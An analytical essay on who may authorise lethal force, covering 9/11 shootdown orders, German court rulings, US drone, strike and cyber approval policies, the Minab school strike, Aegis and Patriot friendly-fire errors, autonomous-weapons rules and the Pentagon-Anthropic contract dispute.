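The Bush administration soon delegated the decision deliberately. Newspapers reported in late September 2001 that two Air Force generals could now order the destruction of a hijacked airliner without asking the president. They were Arnold, who was responsible for the air defence of the continental United States and had sent the message of 10:31, and Norton Schwartz, who had the equivalent post in Alaska. They could use this authority only as a last resort, when there was no time to reach the president, the defence secretary or the head of NORAD before an attack.

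This was pre-delegation much like Eisenhower's for air defence, which also applied when time was short. If the decision belongs to two named generals instead of every lead pilot, officers further down know whose order to expect. That might have helped the confused staff of the northeastern sector.

Delegation would not necessarily have stopped United 93. If the plane had still been flying at 10:07, NORAD would have had between 6 and 16 minutes to find it, get permission, send the order to the pilots, and have them authenticate the order, intercept the plane and fire. Delegation would have shortened only the step of getting permission. The sector heard of the hijacking too late to prepare, and it never found United 93 on radar because the plane had already crashed. Earlier warning from the FAA would probably have helped more than earlier permission to shoot.

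### The German law and the passengers' dignity

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He landed after getting the telephone call he wanted.

With this and the American attacks in mind, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, which became law in January 2005. It let the air force shoot down an aircraft if the people controlling it apparently meant to use it to kill others and nothing else could stop them. Pilots first had to try to warn and redirect the aircraft, then fire warning shots or try to force it to land. Only the defence minister, or the minister standing in for him, could order the final shot, so no general had the authority that Arnold and Schwartz had.

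Six people challenged the Act, arguing that it allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court agreed and declared the power to shoot void. The Court reasoned that if the state shoots down passengers and crew to save people on the ground, it treats them as mere objects in a rescue operation, which violates their human dignity. The judges called the idea that people consent to this when they board a plane an "entirely preposterous fiction". They also held that the constitution protects life regardless of how long it is likely to last, so it did not matter that the passengers might have only minutes to live.

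The Court also doubted that anybody would know enough to give the order. A German pilots' association had told it that interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, and that the hijackers' aims would generally remain a guess until the end. Waiting also gives the people on board time to act, which might make the shot unnecessary. On United 93, the passengers began their revolt at 9:57 and the plane crashed six minutes later.

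This part of the judgment does not depend on who gives the order. If the state may not kill the passengers, even a unanimous cabinet may not order it. The Court did not decide whether criminal law would punish someone who gave or carried out such an order. It saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only attackers aboard, since an attacker can save himself by turning away. But it struck down the whole power because it held at the time that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such an emergency.

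### Only the cabinet may decide

The other German dispute was over who could send the armed forces into action. In an emergency affecting more than one German state, the constitution gives this decision to "the Federal Government", meaning the chancellor and all the ministers together. The Act let the defence minister decide if the cabinet could not do so in time, and its drafters expected that to be the usual case.

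The Federal Constitutional Court (2012), with its two chambers sitting together, reversed the earlier ban on military weapons. The armed forces may use them as a last resort when a catastrophe is already under way and serious harm is imminent, but the cabinet must decide as a body, even in an emergency. As a result, the defence minister's power to take urgent decisions in these emergencies was void, according to *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), the Court's summary of its order of 20 March 2013.

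The requirement covers any operation in which the armed forces coerce or threaten somebody, not only irreversible acts. In an emergency spanning several states, the cabinet therefore has to meet before a fighter may fire a warning shot. The 2013 order left the defence minister's authority intact for emergencies within a single state.

### The argument from legitimacy

The German judges asked whose decision it was, whereas most arguments about delegation compare how much harm each arrangement is likely to do. In the 2012 order, they reasoned that an office-holder, unlike a person waiving his own rights, cannot freely give away a power that the constitution has assigned to him. The cabinet therefore could not delegate this decision to one minister, and parliament could not do so by passing a law. The article assigning the decision to the cabinet makes no exception for urgent cases, although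 other articles do, such as the one on searching homes. The judges refused to add an exception to close a gap in protection, because the text was the outcome of a long and bitter political debate.

That debate was about keeping soldiers out of domestic politics. Justice Reinhard Gaier, who agreed with his colleagues about the cabinet but not about military weapons, wrote in a separate opinion that the constitution is partly a renunciation of German militarism. A power that lets one minister deploy the armed forces at home might be useful in a hijacking but dangerous in a political crisis, and comparing only hijackings would miss that danger.

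The Court's 2006 judgment recognized that the whole cabinet would generally have too little time to order a shootdown, but it did not treat this as a reason to let a single minister decide. Requiring cabinet approval can therefore rule out a shootdown by default. If an aircraft is ten minutes away and the cabinet needs an hour, the armed forces will do nothing, whatever the ministers would have wanted.

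A defender of the rule can answer that the people who wrote the constitution chose the default, and that their successors can change it. According to Gaier, the government tried to amend the constitution after 2006 but could not get the necessary majority. This makes the default legitimate, though it may still be unwise.

The delay makes no legal difference when an airliner is full of passengers, because the cabinet could not lawfully order it shot down even if it met in time. The reply is much stronger when shooting would be lawful, as with an armed drone heading for a crowd, because the only obstacle then is that the cabinet cannot meet quickly enough.

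People may also break a rule that is too slow. A minister or pilot who acts anyway would have no legal conditions to guide him. Something similar happened at Andrews, where the official chain of command had produced no usable order and others improvised a much looser one.

### Drones and the changes of 2026

In February 2026, Germany's parliament amended the Aviation Security Act after suspected Russian drones had appeared over airports and other important sites. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeswehr bekommt mehr Rechte zur Abwehr von Drohnen* (2026) reports that the law now expressly allows the armed forces to shoot down unmanned aircraft when they are helping the police. Volksstimme's *Amtshilfe der Bundeswehr bei Drohnen-Abwehr* adds that weapons remain a last resort, for use when a drone is presumably meant to attack people or a critical facility. A presumption would be a dangerously low standard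 for shooting down an airliner, but a mistake about a drone usually destroys only a machine, though falling debris could hit someone.

It is less clear who decides. Gamereactor's *Deutschland gewährt dem Militär umfassendere Befugnisse zur Bekämpfung von Drohnen*, a gaming website's summary of a Reuters report, states that the defence ministry can authorise operations by itself in urgent cases. If that is right, the position is roughly this:

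| Situation in Germany | Who may decide |
|---|---|
| Shooting down an aircraft with innocent people aboard | Nobody |
| Warning shots or a forced landing, in an emergency across several states | The whole cabinet |
| The same, in an emergency within one state | The defence minister |
| Shooting down a dangerous drone at the request of civilian authorities | The defence ministry, in urgent cases |

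The ministry's new power in the last row may conflict with the 2013 order. If the ministry used it in an emergency across several states, it would be exercising much the same authority that the Court struck down. The power is more likely to be constitutional if it covers only help for a single state, where the constitution does not reserve the decision for the cabinet.

The authority may soon move further from the cabinet. *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026) reports that the federal government and the states were discussing new drone defence powers in September, including rules for private operators, after a series of sabotage attacks on companies and important facilities.

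## Who approves American air strikes and cyber operations

An American president can change who approves an air strike by signing a memorandum, while Germany needs an act of parliament, and sometimes a constitutional amendment, to change who may order a shootdown. For strikes on suspected terrorists outside war zones, Barack Obama set strict rules in 2013, Donald Trump loosened them in 2017, Joe Biden restored most of them in 2022, and Trump's administration loosened them again in 2025.

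### Strikes outside war zones

Approval was slow even before the first of these policies. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Each strike needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, and a single objection stopped it. If each of the seven independently approved 95% of justified strikes, about 30% of those strikes would still be blocked.

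The Obama White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. Capture had to be infeasible, and the local government had to be unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. The president approved a plan that set out the aims of the operations and how long the authority would last. The head of the agency in charge could then approve a named target, but only if the relevant cabinet-level officials were unanimous and the president had been told. If they disagreed, or the target was an American, the president decided.

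The president approved plans and sometimes names, and subordinates judged on the day whether the conditions were met, so this was not quite central approval of each strike.

Eisenhower's instructions let commanders act alone when there was no time to ask, but under Obama's 2013 rules, an agency that wanted to depart from its plan because a target might soon escape had to go to the president. This makes sense if a suspect who escapes today can usually be found again. Waiting is more dangerous when troops are under attack, and the regional command could approve defensive strikes without asking the White House.

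Trump's replacement policy, the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), let an agency propose a whole campaign at once, provided the proposal named the level of command that would approve strikes. The president still had to approve action against any terrorist group not covered by an earlier proposal. The near-certainty standard for non-combatants remained, but Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook* finds that Trump relaxed the standard for confirming that the target was present. Two former members of Obama's National Security Council staff, writing for the research organisation CNAS (2018), noted that responsibility had moved to lower-level commanders.

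On paper, Biden's policy required the president to approve more than Obama's had, although it looked like a return to Obama's rules. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required him to approve every named target himself. His approval normally lasted until the next annual review. Until then, any agency with an approved plan for the country could strike that person without asking him again.

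In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and let them strike without case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. An official said in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) that military leaders had complained that White House involvement made them too slow to hit targets that might soon move. Another official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but inherently raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

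| Policy | Who approved | Certainty required | Left to subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | The president for plans; agency heads for named targets, if officials were unanimous | Near certainty that the target was present and no non-combatant would be hurt | Judging whether the conditions held |
| Trump, 2017 | The president for new terrorist groups; senior officials for many other proposals | Near certainty for non-combatants, less for the target's presence | Approving strikes, at the level each proposal set |
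| Biden, 2022 | The president for country plans and named targets | Near certainty that the target belonged to an approved group and no non-combatant would be hurt | Judging whether the conditions held |
| Trump, 2025 | Commanders | Not public | Choosing targets and approving strikes |

Outsiders learned the details of the first three policies late. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York Times had to sue for each of them.

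Presidents could also avoid their own rules by reclassifying a place as an "area of active hostilities". Obama did this for the Libyan city of Surt in summer 2016, and Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* quotes a count of 420 strikes there within a few months. Trump loosened the rules in parts of Somalia the same way in 2017. Common Dreams (2017) reported that General Thomas Waldhauser, head of Africa Command, had said this would let his forces attack targets "in a more rapid fashion".

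The effect of the level of approval is hard to determine. An analysis cited by the Stimson Center found that American drone strikes averaged about one a day in Trump's first three months, compared with one every 5.4 days under Obama. But Trump did not issue his general rules until that autumn, and the Obama figure is an average over eight years in which the wars changed. Just Security reports that civilian casualties generally declined where Obama's rules applied. Those rules also required more certainty, so the separate effect of presidential approval is unclear.

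### Iraq and Syria after December 2016

None of these policies governed the main war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In December 2016, a month before Trump took office, the American commander there, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, let more of the officers advising Iraqi troops near the front call in strikes directly. The Associated Press reported that they had previously requested them through a headquarters in Baghdad. The change was meant to speed up support for the Iraqi attack on Mosul.

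Civilian deaths then rose sharply. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that the American-led coalition killed at least 3,900 civilians in 2017, about three times its minimum estimate for 2016. Coalition aircraft released only 29% more weapons in 2017, about 39,600 compared with 30,700 the year before, according to American air force figures. The minimum number of deaths per hundred weapons therefore rose from about four to about ten. This is only a rough measure, because Airwars also counted deaths from artillery.

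The increase coincided with the delegation, but also with the worst urban fighting of the war. In 2017 the coalition was bombing crowded western Mosul and then Raqqa, in Syria, where the Islamic State stopped many residents from leaving. A bomb that would have killed nobody in open country could kill a family there, whoever approved it. The military also adopted a tactic that traps civilians in a city along with its defenders. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in May 2017 that Trump had delegated more authority and had also told the military to surround Islamic State fighters instead of driving them out of one town after another.

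A more senior approver might have done little to prevent the deadliest known strike in Mosul. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers brought down a building and killed at least 105 civilians. The American inquiry concluded that the bomb had set off explosives the Islamic State had placed there, and that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi forces had known about the people sheltering inside. A general in Baghdad with the same information would probably have approved the strike. He might have asked for a longer look at the building first, which is the main protection a slower process offers.

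Official casualty figures are too unreliable to settle the matter. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample includes strikes from before and after the delegation, so it shows the undercounting but not the effect of the new rule. A fair test would compare strikes approved by officers of different ranks but carried out in the same city during the same weeks, and nobody appears to have published one.

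Troops could also bypass senior approval by claiming self-defence. In March 2019 an American strike near Baghuz, in Syria, may have killed up to 80 civilians, according to Just Security. The New York Times later reported that the special operations unit behind the strike had approved it as self-defence, and that by late 2018 the unit was claiming self-defence for about 80% of the strikes it called in. A rule that lets troops skip approval when they are in danger gives them a reason to describe more situations as dangerous.

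### Cyber operations

Approval for cyber operations also moved down the chain of command. Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, or PPD-20, in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. It required the president's specific approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. In an emergency, when an attack was imminent or under way and there was no time to get the president's approval, the defence secretary could order a response, provided that it was non-lethal and limited to what was needed to stop the threat.

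In August 2018 Trump replaced this directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, or NSPM-13. The text is still secret, but in 2020 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, Paul Ney, said it allowed the president to delegate defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The delegation was no longer confined to emergencies. Biden revised the memorandum in 2022 but reportedly kept most of it.

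The usual argument for such delegation is speed. Feaver and Geers point out that a cyberattack may do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence, let alone called the president. They therefore suggest that the cyber equivalent of nuclear pre-delegation might be an automated response. There are two other reasons to delegate. Many cyberattacks use a method the defenders have never seen, so a permission with narrow conditions may not cover the next attack. Political leaders may also understand too little about hacking to choose well between the options.

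Feaver and Geers think these reasons mostly support delegating defence. A system administrator can block malicious code without knowing who sent it, and can unblock it if he was wrong. Administrators already have that authority over their own networks. Striking back requires knowing who the attacker is, and attackers often route their attacks through other people's hacked computers. Moonlight Maze, an investigation into the theft of American military research, lasted several years and produced "disturbingly few clues" about who was responsible. A commander with advance permission to retaliate within minutes could easily hit the wrong country.

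An attack on a foreign network also takes months or years to prepare, which usually leaves time to ask the president. So the argument from machine speed supports the emergency exception in the 2012 directive better than the wider delegation of 2018. The best argument for the 2018 change is that a review can take weeks, and by then a team may have lost its access to an enemy's system because somebody there updated the software.

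Mistakes in cyberattacks are also easier to repair than mistakes in bombing, because many effects of a cyberattack are temporary. But destroyed data may be lost permanently, and malicious code can spread further than its makers intended. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was supposed to stay secret, but Feaver and Geers mention that an error in its code may have exposed it. The president reportedly approved the operation, but his approval could not protect against a programming mistake.

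The government has since gone outside the chain of command. In August 2026, Tucker reported in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* that the White House was authorising private cyber firms to strike foreign targets. An officer who exceeds his orders can face a court martial, but the government cannot command a company's employees in the same way, so the terms of each authorisation will matter a great deal.

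### Fordow and Minab

Burak Oktenli thinks the timing of human judgement deserves more attention. In *The Hour That Worked*, a 2026 commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, he compares two American operations against Iran. On the night of 21 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Planners had chosen the targets, the weapons and the number of bombs long before take-off, so the pilots had few important decisions left to make. Oktenli accepts that this was not pre-delegation, but he sees a likeness, because in both cases people make the hard decision beforehand, without time pressure.

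The campaign that began on 28 February 2026 was far larger and faster. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff prepare targets. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven had reduced hours of work to minutes.

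That first day, American cruise missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Recent press reports put the number of dead at more than 150, and Iranian state media put it at 182. Most were children. The school stood on land that was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards compound. TRT World's *One of the most devastating military errors* cites a March New York Times report that a preliminary military inquiry found Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Members of Congress were still demanding the inquiry's findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

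Oktenli blames the process. In his account, no step required anyone to ask whether the nine-year-old data was still correct, because the military had shortened the time in which someone would have asked.

Later reporting contradicts part of this. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target software did warn users when information needed rechecking, but commanders who wanted to move quickly set the warnings aside. If the sources are right, the process included a check, but commanders could waive it.

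Other safeguards had also failed. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's investigation, reports that commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by about 2017, and a football field a year later. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials who gave these accounts are anonymous, and some may want to shift the blame, but they agree that the information needed to spare the school existed.

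Oktenli raises two objections to his own comparison. One is that Fordow was an easier problem, with a few sites that intelligence agencies had watched for years. He concedes that this explains part of the difference, but it may explain more than he allows. If the data are wrong for one target in 200, a strike on three sites has about a 1.5% chance of including a mistake, while a list of 1,000 targets will contain five mistakes on average. The lack of mistakes at Fordow is therefore weak evidence that its method was better.

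But the Minab target was not hard to check. It was a fixed site that had been in the database for years, and the United States chose when to start the war. If checking a target took three hours, 75 people could have checked 1,000 in a 40-hour week. According to CNN, analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached every fixed site when the strikes began.

He also considers the objection that no military can script every operation in advance. He answers that he asks only for an "inspectable point", at which somebody has used their authority and confirmed the data, and which others can examine. This is a reasonable demand for fixed targets, but it is harder to meet for a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, where the information is fresh but a second reviewer may take too long.

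A decision made early can be out of date by the time of the strike, a drawback that the comparison with Fordow does not show. Somebody had correctly listed the Minab site as military, but the building later became a school. Decisions made in advance therefore need an expiry date or a fresh check shortly before the strike. Central approval alone would not have helped, because an official in Washington reviewing the target list would have relied on the same database.

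Allies also need a chance to review strikes before they happen. In a coalition, each country's representative can usually refuse to take part in a strike that breaks national rules, a right known as a red card. Oktenli argues that this right becomes meaningless if targeting takes seconds, because nobody has time to look at the evidence and object. Letting allies check the target list beforehand would preserve the right, at least for fixed targets.

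After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The function will help only if commanders cannot dismiss its warnings as easily as they reportedly dismissed the earlier ones. For example, they could be required to have a second officer record why an old target is still valid before anyone fires at it.

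## Air defence systems that can fire on their own

A second officer can recheck a building before a strike, but has almost no time to recheck an incoming missile. If a missile flies 5 metres above the sea, the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar 20 metres up until it is about 28 kilometres away. At just under the speed of sound, it reaches the ship some 90 seconds later, and a supersonic missile may need only 30. The crew has to notice the missile, decide what it is and fire in that time, which may be too short even to explain the situation to headquarters.

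Armed forces automated air defence before most other uses of force, partly because twenty missiles at once may overwhelm a crew that could deal with one. Missiles also seemed easy to describe to a computer, since few other things in the sky move like them. It is harder to tell fighters from residents in a town.

### From advice to automatic fire

Air defence systems can run in several modes, which leave different amounts to the operator:

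| Mode | What the machine does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Tracks objects and suggests what they are | Chooses a target and fires | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Selects a target and prepares the shot | Approves the shot | No shot |
| Supervised automatic | Selects a target and fires | Can stop the shot | The machine fires |
| Unsupervised | Selects a target and fires | Nothing | The machine fires |

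The same crew may use the same screen in semi-automatic and supervised automatic operation, but if the operator hesitates, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in supervised automatic mode. Patriot, the American army's main system against aircraft and missiles, can work in either mode. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

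### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles, but Captain Will Rogers, not Aegis, chose the target, and he turned the firing key himself.

He had full authority to do so. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired on the aircraft, and commanders responded by revising the rules of engagement to stress that a captain need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. If there was no time to call a superior, he could declare an aircraft hostile on his own. The new rules also made it more likely that a captain would fire on an aircraft by mistake.

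When the airliner took off, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The flight was 27 minutes late, it came from an airfield that military aircraft also used, and it was heading towards the ship. A standing order told crews to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) later compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had told Rogers:

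| | What Aegis recorded | What Rogers heard |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code that civilian aircraft use | A code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet | Falling in the last half-minute |
| Position | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor | Veering into an attack position |

The false identification probably came from a setting on one operator's console. He had pointed his equipment at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so he may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

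The error about height is harder to explain. A petty officer who was convinced the aircraft was an F-14 kept reporting that it was descending, and ended up shouting. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what he expects. He may also have read out the aircraft's shrinking distance, which others took for its height. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his console. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show height.

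About three minutes before the shot, an officer jumped up and said, correctly, that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, eighteen miles away, had already judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship, and some of his crew thought it was an airliner.

Rogers also reported an approaching F-14 to the commander of the task force and asked whether he agreed with firing at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. This was close to central approval, and it took about a minute. But the commander had no way to verify the report, so his approval added no protection against a mistake that the crew of the *Vincennes* had already made.

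Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and waited until it was roughly 10 miles away. He learned almost nothing by waiting, because he was relying on radio warnings that nobody answered. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the pilots were probably too busy climbing to monitor the emergency frequency.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would have had to respond in much the same way to any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

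This does not show that Aegis should have made the decision, because it could not identify types of aircraft and its decision would have depended entirely on the rules people had given it. One rule in the ship's computer marked aircraft as assumed enemies only if they flew at 1,150 knots or more and at 55,000 feet or higher. Under that rule, Aegis would have spared an airliner flying at 380 knots. But under a rule to shoot at anything from Iran that ignored warnings and kept approaching, Aegis would have destroyed the airliner without any human error aboard the ship.

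A better display might have helped more than a different captain or an automatic decision. Crowe recommended showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both this accident and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to choices that procurement officials and contractors made about software.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews in the invasion of Iraq trusted a wrong classification, unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had overlooked correct data. On the night of 22 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery therefore appeared to be the target, and its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence.

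The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) shows how several weak safeguards failed together. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on models from around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew and did not reply to the battery's signal. The aircraft might have answered a second, simpler kind of signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

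The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and it launched the missile. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

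Eleven days later, in April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. More people were involved this time, but they all made the same mistake, as copies of the same program would. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found three main shortfalls behind these incidents. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited defence against a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

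This third shortfall was so dangerous because enemy missiles were rare compared with coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the eleven Patriot engagements. None of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

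The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That can help only if operators are able and willing to disagree with the computer. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Breaking Defense quotes his argument and calls the result "the illusion of human judgment". People who approve a long series of routine requests from software can also get into the habit of deferring to it.

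A person made the decision to fire on the *Vincennes*, and people supervised the Patriot batteries, but neither arrangement prevented a wrongful action. A person adds protection if he has evidence independent of the source of the error, and enough time and training to use it. A second data link or a display that shows altitude may therefore help more than requiring another person's approval.

American forces had another friendly-fire incident in 2026, over Kuwait during the war with Iran, in which nobody died. Its cause was unclear at the time, though New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats it as a warning about automated weapons. Unless investigators establish whether a computer or a person misclassified the aircraft, the incident adds very little to the evidence from 1988 and 2003.

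### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

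This is much looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where to place a weapon, what it may attack and when to switch it on. The directive is therefore a weaker commitment than the pledges that several governments have made about nuclear weapons. It does require realistic testing, legal review, training, and controls that operators can understand. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it.

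Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this senior approval. Neither do operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, as long as they target objects and not people. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

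The exemption for defensive systems is easy to justify, because a ship could be destroyed within seconds if they fail to fire. But it covers much of what Aegis and Patriot do, and these systems have the best-documented fatal mistakes. Allowing them to target only objects also protects people less than it seems to, because aircraft count as objects and the Tornado had two men inside.

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in early 2026. Because it is an internal policy, a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although a December 2023 law requires the secretary to notify Congress of any change.

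### The talks in Geneva and New York

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them. A group of government experts has discussed them in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since 2023 the group's task has been to work out the elements of a possible agreement, and it is due to report to a conference of the convention's members in November 2026.

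Many of the governments involved favour a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and limits on the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed more definite rules, which would ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and weapons designed to target people. Other autonomous weapons could target only military objects, and the rules would limit where and for how long they could operate. Existing missile defences could probably continue under such rules, but their operators might have to switch them off or narrow their targeting criteria when many friendly aircraft were flying nearby.

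The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Russia has opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law is sufficient. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also turned to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks, which took place the following May. But the Assembly's resolutions are not binding, and a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the countries most likely to build these weapons. The United States voted against a similar resolution in 2025.

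### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the American debate over autonomous weapons shifted from treaties to a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic supplied Claude on condition that it not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on access for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused in late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court in response.

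Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might become important for national defence, but said that today's AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The company also argued that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operated without human involvement, but it objected to letting a company decide. It argued that elected governments and the law should set limits on military force, and that commanders could not depend on a supplier whose terms might stop them in the middle of an operation.

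Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly answering different questions. Patriot's record supports Anthropic's caution, because the system mistook aircraft for missiles even though its task was much narrower than a general AI model's would be. That record does not show that a company should make the final decision. The Pentagon has the stronger claim to legitimacy, but "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit because no law bans autonomous weapons and the department can change its own directive.

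### Who answers for a machine's decision

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons even if they make few mistakes. He argued that fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon chooses its own targets, the programmers can say they warned the army about its limits, and the commander can say he could neither predict nor control its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

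The usual reply is that whoever fields the weapon can be held responsible for what it does. A commander who shells a town cannot predict where each shell will land, but he is responsible for deciding to fire. Likewise, an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon accepts the risk of its errors, and those who wrote its criteria are responsible if they wrote them carelessly. Sparrow answers that holding the officer responsible becomes less fair as the machine's choices depend less on anyone's instructions, because the officer may then be blamed for bad luck.

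The reply seems right for a system like Patriot, because people wrote its criteria and could have tightened them. It is less convincing for a weapon whose behaviour even its makers cannot explain. But the officer may still be at fault for using a weapon he had no good reason to trust, even if he is not to blame for the particular target.

Dividing the responsibility among many people is harder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the Patriot's criteria, its crew's training, the aircraft's faulty equipment and the planning of air routes, so each person involved could blame the others.

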